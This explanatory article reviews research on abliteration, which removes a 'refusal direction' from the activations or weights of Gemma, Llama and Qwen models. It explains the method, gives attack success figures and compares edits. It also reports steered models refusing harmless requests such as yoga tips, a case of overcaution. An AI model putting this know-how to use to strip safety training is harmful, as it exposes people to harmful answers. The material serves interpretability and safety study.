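Averaging the vectors over many requests cancels out most of the differences between individual requests, such as whether they are about malware or fraud, and keeps what the harmful requests have in common. It also keeps any accidental difference between the two collections. The harmless requests came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from collections that researchers had built for safety testing, so the two probably differ in style as well as in harmfulness.

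This gives one candidate direction per layer for each prompt position the team reads. The team tested the candidates on a separate set of requests and kept the one that worked best.

The preview post also reports a check that doesn't depend on subtracting averages. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction alone separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference in means. So the largest variation in the model's internal state at that point was between harmful and harmless requests. This check can't show that the model uses the difference when it refuses, so the team had to intervene in the model to test that.

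*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of newer Qwen and Llama models, still extracts the direction this way, but compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This comparison captures refusal more directly, because a model may answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

### Removing a direction from a vector

To remove a direction from an activation, directional ablation measures how far the activation lies along r and subtracts that much of r. For an activation x and a unit vector r, the result is

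x′ = x − r(r · x).

Take x = (2, 1) and the direction from the example, r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product r · x is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Multiplying r by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting that from x leaves

x′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new vector x′ has no component along r, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Its components at right angles to r are unchanged. If r carries the distinction between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, x′ no longer contains that distinction for any request.

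In two dimensions this is a drastic change, since x′ is less than half as long as x. But the residual stream of the first Gemma 7B has 3,072 dimensions, and the operation leaves 3,071 of them unchanged, so it is at least plausible that a model could lose its refusals and keep its grammar, knowledge and arithmetic.

Later layers could write the direction back into the stream after a single subtraction, so the team subtracted it throughout the network, at every token.

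### What happened to Gemma and the other models

For the removal test, the team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. They gave each answer a refusal score, based on keyword matching, and a safety score, based on whether Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled it safe. Both scores fell sharply in all 13 models, including the two Gemma models.

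For the addition test, the team gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and added d to the residual stream at a single layer. In the two-dimensional example, this moves a typical harmless request from (1, 1) to (1, 1) + (3, 4) = (4, 5), the average for harmful requests. The models then refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga for physical health. In the preview post, the same model refused to name five books on machine learning, saying that would be unethical and potentially harmful, and described the use of games in education as dangerous.

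Arditi and colleagues plot their scores as bars on a chart. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) gives exact figures for Gemma from an independent repeat, using the same two scores and the same 100 harmful requests. The model was the 7B chat version of Gemma 1.1.

| Model | Refused harmful requests: original | Refused harmful requests: direction removed | Safe answers: original | Safe answers: direction removed | Refused harmless requests: direction added |
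|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92% | 14% | 96% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97% | 7% | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 99% | 0% | 99% | 16% | 91% |

Before the change, the three models had refused at most 1% of the harmless requests.

Ablation worked on Gemma, though a little less completely than on the others. After ablation, Gemma still used a refusal phrase in 14 of its 100 answers, but the classifier labelled 32 as safe. So at least 18 of the answers labelled safe contained no refusal phrase. Some were probably evasive or too vague to be harmful.

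The result for Gemma also depended on the test set. The ablated model gave safe answers to 23% of requests from AdvBench and 42% of requests from HarmBench, while Llama 2 and Qwen stayed between 16% and 28% on all three sets. Teo and colleagues also tried a milder attack that shifts activations along the direction without removing it everywhere. Gemma then still refused 41% of the JailbreakBench requests, while Llama 2 refused 3% and Qwen 11%. So the estimated direction seems to have captured somewhat less of Gemma's refusal behaviour than of the other models'. These are single measurements on one Gemma model, and Teo and colleagues used the same method to find the direction in each family, without adapting it to Gemma.

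### Why the two tests support a causal claim

Finding a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests proves very little by itself. A thermometer reading separates people with a fever from people without one, but changing the reading doesn't cure the fever. The refusal direction could likewise have been something the model computes but never uses.

According to the preview post, if the direction drives refusal, erasing it should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal. Damage or confusion could explain either result alone, but it is much harder for them to explain both. Erasing a direction might damage the model and break refusal first, and injecting a large vector might confuse the model into refusing. But damage alone would not make the model write well-formed refusals to requests for yoga tips when the same direction is added.

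When Teo and colleagues repeated the experiment and added the direction to Gemma, the perplexity of its answers to harmless prompts rose from 1.27 to 1.72. Perplexity is low when a language model finds text predictable, so a value of 1.72 suggests that Gemma was still writing ordinary sentences, not gibberish.

Arditi and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that leaves the weights unchanged and instead appends a string of optimised, nonsensical text to a harmful request. In one small Qwen model, such a string weakened the refusal direction in the residual stream, apparently because the attention heads that normally contribute to it shifted their attention from the request to the appended text. This was one string and one model, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that the direction is involved in refusal.

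The two tests show that the direction carries the effect from the request to the refusal. As the team acknowledges, it is still largely unknown how the earlier layers compute the direction from the text and how the later layers turn it into the words "I am unable". It also may not be the only direction that can switch refusal on and off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal.

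### A permanent change, and its cost

The alteration described so far lasts only while a program intervenes in the running model. Arditi and colleagues showed that a one-time change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Every contribution to the residual stream passes through the model's weights, so changing them can prevent every component from writing along r. The result is an ordinary model file of the same size that runs in the same software as the original.

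This version matters most outside research because it requires no training run and no collection of harmful answers. Once one person has made the file, others can use it without understanding how it works. Abliteration began with this version, though it now includes edits that work in other ways.

The team ran the altered models on standard tests of ability to see what else the edit had changed. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, GSM8K has school maths problems, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods.

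| Test | Gemma 7B, original | Gemma 7B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.1 | 44.7 |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. The drop on TruthfulQA is larger and appeared across the models the team altered, so it is probably real. Arditi and colleagues found that many of the benchmark's questions are close to topics a model might refuse to discuss, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. A model that no longer refuses requests may also be less likely to challenge a false premise. Other researchers had earlier seen TruthfulQA scores fall after fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, so the drop may come from the missing refusals rather than from this method of removing them.

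These scores are reassuring for anyone who wants a capable model without refusals, but they cover only a narrow part of what people use a chat model for. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model now writes worse essays or loses track of a long conversation. Arditi and colleagues consider each of their coherence measures flawed, so they used several.

### Llama 2's system prompt

The paper also compares the weight edit with other jailbreaks on 159 HarmBench requests. The comparison covers Llama 2 and Qwen but not Gemma, so it can't rank the three families. One of the Llama 2 results matters for interpreting any success rate.

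A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Meta's default prompt for Llama 2 told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. With that prompt, the altered Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 36 of 159 requests (22.6%). Without it, the same altered model gave harmful answers to 127 (79.9%). Qwen's rates changed far less when the team removed its system prompt.

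The likely reason is that a model can decline a request in more than one way. Safety tuning trains it to refuse harmful requests, and the edit removes that trained refusal. But the edited model still follows instructions, and Llama 2's default prompt is an instruction not to produce harmful content. The model can decline by following that instruction, much as it would follow a request to answer in French.

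The default system prompt is little protection against someone who runs an altered model on their own computer, because that person also writes the system prompt. It matters more for research. Testing Llama 2 only with its default prompt would suggest that the edit mostly fails, and comparing that result with a Gemma tested without a system prompt would make Llama look far more robust. Teo and colleagues found that 28% of the ablated Llama 2's answers to HarmBench requests were safe, so 72% were unsafe. That is much closer to the 79.9% measured without the prompt than to the 22.6% measured with it, so they probably tested without the prompt, although they used a different judge.

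### What the direction might represent

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does and make no claim about what it means. It could represent refusal itself, harm or danger that leads the model to refuse, or something with no simple description.

There is evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. The harmfulness directions that Zou and others found in Vicuna classified requests accurately even after a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports that Zhao and others later extracted one direction for harmfulness from the request itself and another for refusal from the text just after it. Changing each direction had a different effect. If so, a model without its refusal direction may still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, which fits the results in *Any-Depth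 Alignment*.

It is also unclear why a single direction can represent something as complicated as refusal. Teo and colleagues suggest that the more dimensions a model's residual stream has, the more easily the model can give an abstract concept its own direction. They tested this with prompts about positive and negative emotions in four models. The two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in the two models with more than 3,000 dimensions, but overlapped in the two smaller ones. If they are right, larger models will be easier to attack in this way. But the four models also differ in age, training data and overall ability, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions. Gemma 2B is also some evidence against the idea, because removing the refusal direction worked there even though its residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions.

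The team also cautions that the models it studied may not be typical of larger ones, of closed commercial models or of models trained differently in future. Its method for finding the direction relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best one, so the paper is more of a proof that such directions exist than a guide to finding the ideal one. A failure to remove every refusal from Gemma might therefore mean that its safety tuning was more robust, or only that the estimate of its direction was poor. The experiments cover only Gemma's first generation, and Google has since changed both the models and their post-training.

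### Did publishing the method add to the risk?

In the paper's ethics statement, Arditi and colleagues defend publishing a cheap way to strip the safeguards from popular models. They accept that the method makes this slightly easier, and they estimate that altering a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. But they argue that it does not substantially change the risk of releasing open weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. The preview post adds that each of the models has a public pretrained version that never had safety training. The team hoped a clear demonstration would lead to better safety tuning and better-informed decisions about whether to release more powerful models.

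The comparison with fine-tuning is reasonable, because Qi and colleagues had shown the year before that fine-tuning could cheaply remove a model's safety training. Someone determined to get harmful answers from an open model in 2024 did not need this paper. The point about pretrained versions is weaker, because few people would choose one over an altered chat model.

The argument leaves out how many people would bother. Fine-tuning needs a dataset, some of it harmful if the aim is to remove refusals thoroughly, and a training run that can go wrong. Directional ablation needs no harmful answers and no training. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented on the preview post that he had assumed anyone who cared enough would simply fine-tune a model, and added, "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" He guesses that ablation spread because it was easier and cheaper, and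 because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

Nanda still thinks the paper made little difference to the availability of models without refusals, since only one person needs to alter an open model and share the copy for everyone else to use it. He is judging his own project, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But his reasoning shows a problem with measuring risk by the cost of the attack. If one person's work can serve thousands of users, whether that person spends $5 or $500 matters less than whether anyone makes a good altered copy and shares it.

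## Is refusal in Gemma one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from the residual stream mostly stopped first-generation Gemma from refusing harmful requests. Since then, several groups have found many directions that affect refusal in the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single edit can remove most refusals of harmful requests even if the model represents many kinds of refusal and many other edits can also switch refusal off.

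### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 paper from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, examines whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for different reasons. It covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7B Qwen. The team drew 11 sets of requests from four public benchmarks. Seven sets cover harmful or sensitive subjects, such as crime and hate speech. The other four cover requests that a model can't sensibly answer because they lack information, ask about something nobody can know, assume that the model has a body or feelings, or need an ability it lacks, such as listening to audio. The team estimated 11 directions per model, one from 32 requests in each set, again by comparing averages with those for ordinary requests.

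To compare two directions of length one, the team took their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Typical values in Gemma were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. The directions for crime and hate speech were close together, at 0.92, while those for general harmful requests and incomplete requests were almost at right angles, at 0.13. Sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps, because directions from different samples of the same kind of request usually had dot products of 0.95 or higher. Two directions with a dot product of 0.5 are still related, because random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional residual stream almost always have a dot product within a few hundredths of zero.

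The team then added each direction to Gemma's activations and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Their effects differed more at moderate strength. At one such setting, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of the harmless prompts, while the one for hate speech made it refuse all of them.

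Gemma's reasons for refusing also depended on the direction. When the team asked how to steal money from an old lady, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma answer that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it couldn't understand the question. A judge model sorted 25 refusals per direction by the reason given, and the table shows the most common reason for each. The last column comes from a separate test. The team removed a single direction, estimated from harmful requests, and counted how many of 47 previously refused requests of each kind Gemma still refused.

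| Kind of request | Most common reason when the team added its direction | Still refused after removal of one safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Harm or ethics (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | Harm or ethics (72%) | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | Harm or ethics (100%) | 0% |
| Requests from a test of excessive caution | Harm or ethics (60%) | 4% |
| Professional advice | Harm or ethics (100%) | 6% |
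| General harmful requests | Harm or ethics (100%) | 11% |
| Other safety concerns | Harm or ethics (56%) | 15% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | 34% |
| Questions nobody can answer | Lack of ability (92%) | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |
| Tasks the model has no means to do | Lack of ability (100%) | 45% |

The ablation that stopped Gemma from refusing requests about crime left nearly half of its "I can't do that" answers in place. These answers have little to do with safety tuning in the usual sense, since an answer like "I can't hear audio files" is accurate.

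### Which direction the team removed

Another removal test seems to contradict the single-direction account. The team pooled 227 requests that Gemma had refused, covering all 11 kinds, then removed one direction at a time and counted how many refusals disappeared.

| Source of the removed direction | All refusals lost | Harmful or sensitive requests | Requests the model can't sensibly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
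| General harmful requests only | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Crime only (best of the 11) | 14.1% | 17.8% | 4.7% |
| Even mix of all 11 kinds, average of five runs | 45.8% | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Separate sample of 32 harmful requests | 75.8% | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Mix with stricter selection, average of five runs | 78.9% | 96.2% | 35.0% |

The paper's main results give 81.1% for an even mix of the 11 kinds. According to the appendix, that figure came from the best single run with the stricter selection, and the plain mix did much worse.

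The general harmful requests and the separate sample of 32 came from the same benchmark, but removing the direction computed from the first eliminated 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, while removing the direction computed from the second eliminated 75.8%. When removing a direction has little effect, the direction may just be a poor estimate, so the result doesn't show that refusal is spread over many directions. Removing only the direction from the separate sample also eliminated almost all refusals of harmful or sensitive requests, which supports the original claim of a single direction for that kind of refusal.

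### How different directions can share one switch

A simplified model shows how directions can point different ways and still depend on a common signal. Suppose that each kind of refusal adds two things to the residual stream. One is a common part c that makes the model decline, and the other is a part s_k that gives the reason:

d_k = c + s_k.

Suppose two refusal directions share a component c = (1, 0, 0), and each also has its own component for the reason given, (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The directions are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which are 60 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.5). Adding either one also adds c, so the model refuses in both cases but gives a different reason each time.

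Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from c, however, leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0), so half of the common signal remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. If there are 11 kinds of refusal whose reasons are all at right angles, averaging their directions mostly averages out the reasons, and removing that average leaves only 1/12 of c. In this example, removing the direction for one kind of refusal works badly and removing a mixture works well, even though only c needed to be removed.

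This explanation fits much of what the team found in Gemma, but not all of it. If it were fully correct, the plain mixture should have worked better than it did. It also doesn't explain the "I can't" answers that survived every removal, which seem to depend partly on a separate mechanism.

The team also looked for the common part with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Google has published such dictionaries for Gemma 2 as Gemma Scope. For each kind of refusal, the team listed the 1,000 features most associated with it at layer 20, and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap probably overstates the common part, since only a few features fire for any one token and lists that long must include many weak ones. Steering gives better evidence, because adding a combination of just ten features raised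 refusal in much the same way for every kind, while random features had a much weaker effect.

### Many directions that each work

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of subtracting averages to search for a direction that removed refusals of harmful requests, caused refusals of harmless ones when added, and changed little else. They tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

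Ablating the optimised direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score less than ablating the standard one. The model scored 61.1 before any change, 56.7 without the optimised direction and 52.8 without the standard one. Part of the drop after abliteration therefore comes from how researchers estimate the direction, not from the loss of refusals.

The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They described such a region as a cone, the set of all combinations

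r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_n b_n, with every λ_i ≥ 0,

where the b_i are directions at right angles to one another. In a flat plane with b_1 pointing east and b_2 pointing north, the cone contains every direction from east through northeast to north. The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model family, although the weakest directions worked less well as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

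A cone contains infinitely many directions, but stopping refusal doesn't necessarily require removing infinitely many, or even four. The cone result shows that there are many directions someone could remove to weaken refusal. A separate experiment is needed to find out whether removing one is enough, or whether Gemma has several independent refusal mechanisms that must all be removed.

Two refusal directions can be at right angles and still affect each other. In Gemma 2 2B, the team found a second refusal direction at right angles to the standard one, and removing either of them weakened the other in later layers. Each layer computes its output from everything before it, so a change along one direction can alter what later layers write along another.

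The team therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that passed, and each affected refusal more than a random direction did. Removing more of these directions from Gemma 2 2B made attacks more successful, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction alone. Gemma therefore does have several independent refusal directions, but removing one achieved most of the effect of removing four, and the gains shrank after that.

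Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which came from models with the standard direction removed. They note that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully separate mechanisms. They also can't rule out other regions that control refusal.

### The same direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, varied the language of the requests but not the kind of refusal. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, then tested several models, including Gemma 2 9B, on 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to label each one as compliance or refusal.

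Before any alteration, Gemma complied with 0.4% of the English requests, 7.9% of the Korean ones and 56.6% of those in Yoruba, a West African language. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also complied most often in Yoruba, at 82.9% and 74.0%.

Removing the direction estimated from English prompts greatly increased compliance in every language. In Yoruba, where Gemma already refused least often, compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing any one of them brought compliance in the other languages close to or above 90% in all three model families.

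These results come from the same Gemma 2 9B that kept 98% of its refusals when the Qatar team removed the direction for general harmful requests. The method probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts instead of 32, kept only those with a clear refusal signal, and chose the candidate direction that removed the most refusals in a validation test. Their requests were also all translations of the same harmful prompts, so a common direction across languages doesn't imply that different kinds of refusal, such as "that is illegal" and "I can't see images", share one.

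### Refusals that become deflections

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, November 2026) studied Gemma 2 9B, with a partial repeat on the 2B model. It compared harmful requests with requests about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart.

At a single layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most associated with one kind of request. A judge model then labeled each answer as a refusal, a deflection (which changes the subject or the framing without openly refusing) or neither. Each row of the table covers 20 prompts.

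| Prompts | Layer | Refusal: before → after | Deflection: before → after | Neither: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 100% → 70% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 25% |
| Harmful | 31 | 100% → 75% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 10% |
| About the model itself | 20 | 65% → 40% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 10% |

At layer 31, five of the 20 harmful prompts no longer got a formal refusal, but three of those five got deflections instead, with remarks such as "This is a dangerous request" replacing "I cannot provide instructions". At layer 20, only one of the six lost refusals became a deflection. Even the answers in the last column often discussed legality and risk without giving instructions. Switching off the harm features at layer 20 raised the average compliance score for harmful prompts by only 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 5.

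With 20 prompts per row, a difference of two or three answers could be chance. The intervention was also much milder than abliteration, because it changed only one layer and the rest of the network could rebuild the signal. The results show that refusal can weaken by degrees, but not that a fully abliterated Gemma would deflect.

The study gives stronger evidence on wording. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma answered questions about itself, words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. Gemma still declined, but now said that sharing its instructions could harm others. In another test, they switched on the harm features for harmless questions, and Gemma refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". This happened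 with 8 of 50 harmless questions, and never in 150 trials with random features.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

Zhao and others extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which is evidence that recognising harm and declining are different things inside the model. If they were the same, a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones would also separate refusals from answers.

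The Qatar team tested whether the standard direction in Gemma 2 9B represents refusal alone, using harmless requests that the model refused by mistake. The standard direction is computed as refused harmful requests minus answered harmless ones. If it represented only refusal, refused harmless requests minus answered harmless ones should give the same direction, but the dot product of the two was only about 0.10. The team also compared refused and answered harmful requests, which kept harmfulness constant, and the dot product of that direction with the standard one was only about 0.47. The standard direction therefore seems to contain a good deal of harm recognition as well as refusal. However, mistaken refusals are rare, and the direction estimated from them was less stable than the others.

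The features in Gemma's layers suggest that refusal develops in stages. At layer 9, the features that Khindkar and Povarova linked to harmful requests mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, and switching them off had almost no effect on refusal. At layer 31 of 42, the features concerned apologies and warnings.

This separation may explain Gemma's poor record in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but that models often separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. Gemma may be able to refuse in Yoruba but fail to detect which requests it should refuse.

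### Declining for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after the models' training data ended. The three models answered 30% to 32% correctly. When they failed on questions about the later events, Llama declined in 97.5% of cases and Qwen in about a third, with Gemma in between. Otherwise they confabulated, giving a confident wrong answer.

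Gemma's internal state just before it responded helped to predict whether it would answer or decline. A classifier that read this state beat the best question-only classifier by 16.3 percentage points. Kazei then pushed Gemma's activations towards declining on questions that it had answered wrongly. Moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. A push many times larger than the model's normal activations converted 87%, but part of that effect may come from disrupting the model.

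Pushing the models away from refusal didn't uncover hidden knowledge. In Qwen, a strong push turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers, while Gemma mostly kept declining under moderate pushes. These results suggest that if abliteration also weakened this kind of refusal, the altered model would invent more facts. But Kazei did not test whether this direction is the same as the one for harmful requests. Some refusals survived in Gemma 2 9B after a safety direction was removed, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

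### What either answer means for a defender

If refusal of harmful requests depends mostly on one direction, one good estimate of that direction is enough to remove the refusal. A company can monitor the direction while the model runs if it hosts the model itself, but not if it releases the weights.

Having several refusal directions helps the defender only if more than one can keep the model refusing on its own, because the attacker must then find and remove them all. A cone of directions is worse for the defender, since removing any one of them stops refusal, and protecting the standard direction leaves the attacker with others to try. Some defences try to train redundancy into a model. Gemma 2 has some redundancy for requests that it can't sensibly answer, but seems to have little for harmful ones.

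The kinds of refusal also matter for testing. After the Qatar team removed the direction derived from its separate sample, Gemma 2 9B still refused 24% of the pooled requests but only 4% of the harmful and sensitive ones, so the pooled rate alone could overstate how much of its safety tuning had survived.

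## Did Gemma resist abliteration better than Llama and Qwen?

In March 2025, the month Google released Gemma 3, Maxime Labonne wrote on Hugging Face that it was "much more resilient to abliteration" than models like Qwen 2.5. Labonne, who had published a guide to abliteration the year before, based this on trying a few edits on the model, without a controlled test.

If the remark is right, the most obvious explanation is that Google trained Gemma 3 to refuse more robustly, but Gemma's architecture might also interfere with the usual edit, or the edit might need different settings for Gemma. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to use the same edits, test prompts and method of counting refusals for every model, which they have only partly done.

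### Young's comparison of older and newer models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested a claim by the developer of an optimisation-based edit that direction-based edits work easily on older models but often fail on the latest ones. Young altered ten open-weight models and measured how many harmful requests each one still refused. The models formed five pairs, each with an older and a newer release. Four pairs were models of 22 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo (made by the US research institute Ai2) and Mistral Small families. The fifth was a pair of smaller Qwen models.

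Every model received the same four edits. Three were direction-based: one removed a single estimated direction, one was refined to limit damage to the model's other behaviour, and one removed several directions. The fourth was optimisation-based. The two small models also received a fifth edit, which removed few refusals.

An automated search chose the settings for each edit, with the same number of attempts for every model. Among the versions whose first-token probabilities on harmless prompts stayed close to the original model's, Young kept the one that refused the fewest of 100 development prompts.

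The main test used 972 other harmful prompts, of which 772 came from four public test sets and 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had compiled. WildGuard, a judge model from Ai2, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The table shows how often the two larger Qwen models and the two Gemma models still refused.

| Version | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
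|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.3% | 89.3% | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Direction-based, plain | 73.8% | 90.1% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Direction-based, refined | 45.2% | 40.4% | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| Direction-based, several directions | 65.2% | 67.8% | 42.7% | 38.0% |
| Optimisation-based | 26.6% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 40.4% |

All three direction-based edits left more refusals in each Gemma model than in the Qwen model paired with it in the table. Remaining refusals ranged from 45% to 74% on Gemma 2, compared with 4% to 47% on Qwen2.5, and from 40% to 90% on Gemma 4, compared with 14% to 74% on Qwen3.8. This fits Labonne's impression, although he was writing about a different Gemma model from the two in the table.

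The optimisation-based edit gave a different result. It left more refusals in Gemma 2 than in Qwen2.5, but fewer in Gemma 4 than in Qwen3.8. After the edit, Gemma 4 refused only 6 of the 972 prompts (0.6%), while Qwen3.8 still refused 40.4%.

Someone who wants a model without refusals needs only one edit that works, so we compare the models using the most effective of the four edits for each. Gemma 2 kept the most refusals (26.6%) and Gemma 4 the fewest (0.6%), with the Qwen models in between at 3.9% and 14.0%. Gemma 4 was the hardest of the four models to alter with the plain edit but the easiest with the optimisation-based one.

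The plain edit made Gemma 4 refuse slightly more often than the original, which Young counts as a failed edit. The search could not bring refusals on the development prompts below 98% until the model had drifted thirty times further from the original than the rules allowed. A tester who tried only this edit might have concluded that Gemma 4 was nearly immune to abliteration.

Across all the altered models in the four larger pairs, a second classifier rated only 75.1% of the answers that weren't refusals as harmful.

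### How much of the gap could be chance?

Young designed the study to compare generations within a family, so readers have to compare Gemma and Qwen themselves. Several things could produce a gap between the families even if their safety tuning were equally robust.

The models' starting refusal rates differed too little to explain the results. The original Gemma 2 refused 88.3% of the prompts, and the original Qwen2.5 refused 76.8%. After the refined edit, Gemma 2 still refused about half as often as before, and Qwen2.5 about a twentieth as often. The two newer models started at almost the same rate.

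Another is luck. The search involves random choices, and each result for a larger model comes from a single run. Young repeated the search with a different random seed only for the small Qwen pair, where the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. From those repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single result. For the difference between two results, that gives

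√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points,

so a gap between two models should exceed about 26 points before we take it seriously.

The table shows six gaps between a Gemma model and the Qwen model of the same generation after a direction-based edit. All six are in the same direction and range from 16 to 41 points. Four are above 26 points, two of them only slightly.

Averaging the three direction-based edits gives a steadier comparison. Gemma 2 averages 61.4% and Qwen2.5 averages 31.3%, a gap of 30 points. Gemma 4 averages 66.1% and Qwen3.8 averages 42.1%, a gap of 24. The standard deviation of such a gap is about 7.5 points, so both gaps are at least three standard deviations.

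Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this calculation relies on the generous assumption that results for 27- to 32-billion-parameter models vary as much as those for much smaller ones. The estimate of 9.2 points is uncertain and could be as high as 16.1, in which case the gap between the newer models would be less than two standard deviations. All the larger models also used the same random seed, so their errors may not be independent.

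The optimisation-based results are less secure. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 are 40 points apart, well above the threshold, but the Qwen figure may be too high. Someone else's published version of Qwen3.8, altered with the same kind of edit, refused 26.4% of the same prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's. When Young remeasured the Gemma 4 version after the search, it had drifted slightly further from the original than the rules allowed.

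The results also depend on how much effort goes into removing refusals. Young tested eight altered models published by other people, and four of them refused less often than Young's best version of the same original. For Qwen3.8, the best published version refused 1.4% of the prompts and Young's best refused 14.0%. Those four had average ability scores within one point of the original's. The table therefore shows how many refusals remained after a limited search, and a more determined person could probably remove more. The gap between Gemma and Qwen might shrink with a longer search, since the table doesn't show whether a model is hard to alter or just takes longer.

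### The malicious-code prompts

After direction-based edits, Gemma 4 refused more often than Gemma 2, by 4.7 percentage points on average. The change varied by prompt source, so the average alone doesn't show that Gemma 4 is more robust. The table shows the change in refusal rate from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 for each source, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean Gemma 4 refused more.

| Version | 772 public prompts | 200 malicious-code prompts | All 972 |
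|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −5.7 | +27.0 | +1.0 |
| Average of three direction-based edits | −6.8 | +49.3 | +4.7 |
| Optimisation-based edit | −32.4 | −1.5 | −26.0 |

On the public prompts, Gemma 4 refused less than Gemma 2 both before and after the direction-based edits. The average increase of 4.7 points over all the prompts came entirely from the malicious-code prompts, which make up about a fifth of the test. Without the failed plain edit, the average change would be −1.1 points.

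The original Gemma 4 was already much more likely than Gemma 2 to refuse requests for malicious code. Google may have trained the newer model harder on this subject, or an edit based on general harmful requests may not fully capture refusals about code.

Research on other models gives the second idea some support. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) estimated a separate refusal direction for each of six subjects in five models, none of them a Gemma. The direction for cybersecurity had dot products of only 0.56 to 0.70 with the others, while those for violence and illegal goods had a dot product of 0.94 with each other. So removing a general direction may leave more refusals about hacking than about other subjects. Nobody has tested whether this is why Gemma 4 kept its refusals on the code prompts.

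These 200 prompts also need independent checking. Young compiled them from public sources and described them in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They may be a good test of malicious-code refusals, but a result that depends on one collection is weak evidence that a whole generation of models became more robust.

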